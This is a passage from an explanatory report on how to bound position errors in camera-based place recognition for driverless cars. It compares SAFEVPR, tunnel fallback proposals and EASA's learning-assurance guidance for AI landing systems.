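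*SAFEVPR* (2026) tries to limit the share of accepted place-recognition matches that are wrong, even when the current images look different from the ones used to set the threshold. One existing remedy gives more weight to the examples most like the current images, but under severe changes this left so few useful examples that the software rejected nearly every match. Another adjusts the threshold during use, but it needs to know which matches were correct, and a lost vehicle can't find that out. *SAFEVPR* offers a more robust score for checking matches, without a formal guarantee for arbitrary changes. It also limits wrong matches, not metres of position error, so a car would need a further step to obtain a protection level.

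Saad Saoud and colleagues suggest that a positioning system in a road tunnel should switch from normal to degraded operation when its bound on position error exceeds the alert limit, and to a fallback when the bound is no longer valid. They do not specify how to calculate the bound. They think it should not be called a protection level without evidence of how often it holds, how often it wrongly indicates safety and how quickly the warning comes.

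### What the European aviation regulator expects

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a camera-based landing system as an example in its guidance on machine learning. Daedalean, the Swiss company that developed the system, had worked with EASA on assurance for neural networks in two joint projects in 2020 and 2021. The system uses a camera to find the runway and gives the pilot guidance similar to that of a radio landing system.

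The guidance limits the system to hard-surface runways in daytime and good visibility, as quoted by AIN (2024), an aviation news outlet. The system is classed as Level 1A, the lowest level, in which the AI supports a human who keeps control. In daylight and good visibility, the pilot can usually see the runway and notice a large error. A driverless car in a tunnel has no human to notice such an error, so its developer can't cite this system as a precedent.

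The guidance calls for "learning assurance", which extends the usual development process with steps for data, training and checking the trained model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) follows the guidance by defining a separate operational design domain for the AI component, in more detail than earlier domains for the same function. Its example is collision avoidance, but the idea also suits visual positioning. The domain for a car's place-recognition network could list darkness, snow and blocked views, and the developer would need evidence for each.

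Careful learning assurance can make faults less common, but calculating a protection level also requires the rates at which faults occur individually and together. Bruvik and colleagues had to assume those rates. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which examined landing sites for air taxis, found no standard for certifying visual navigation at these sites or for setting exact integrity requirements for it.

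Aviation is also starting with easier functions. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. If either system misses a warning, the crew still has other instruments and procedures, whereas a car that relies on a wrong position may steer out of its lane.
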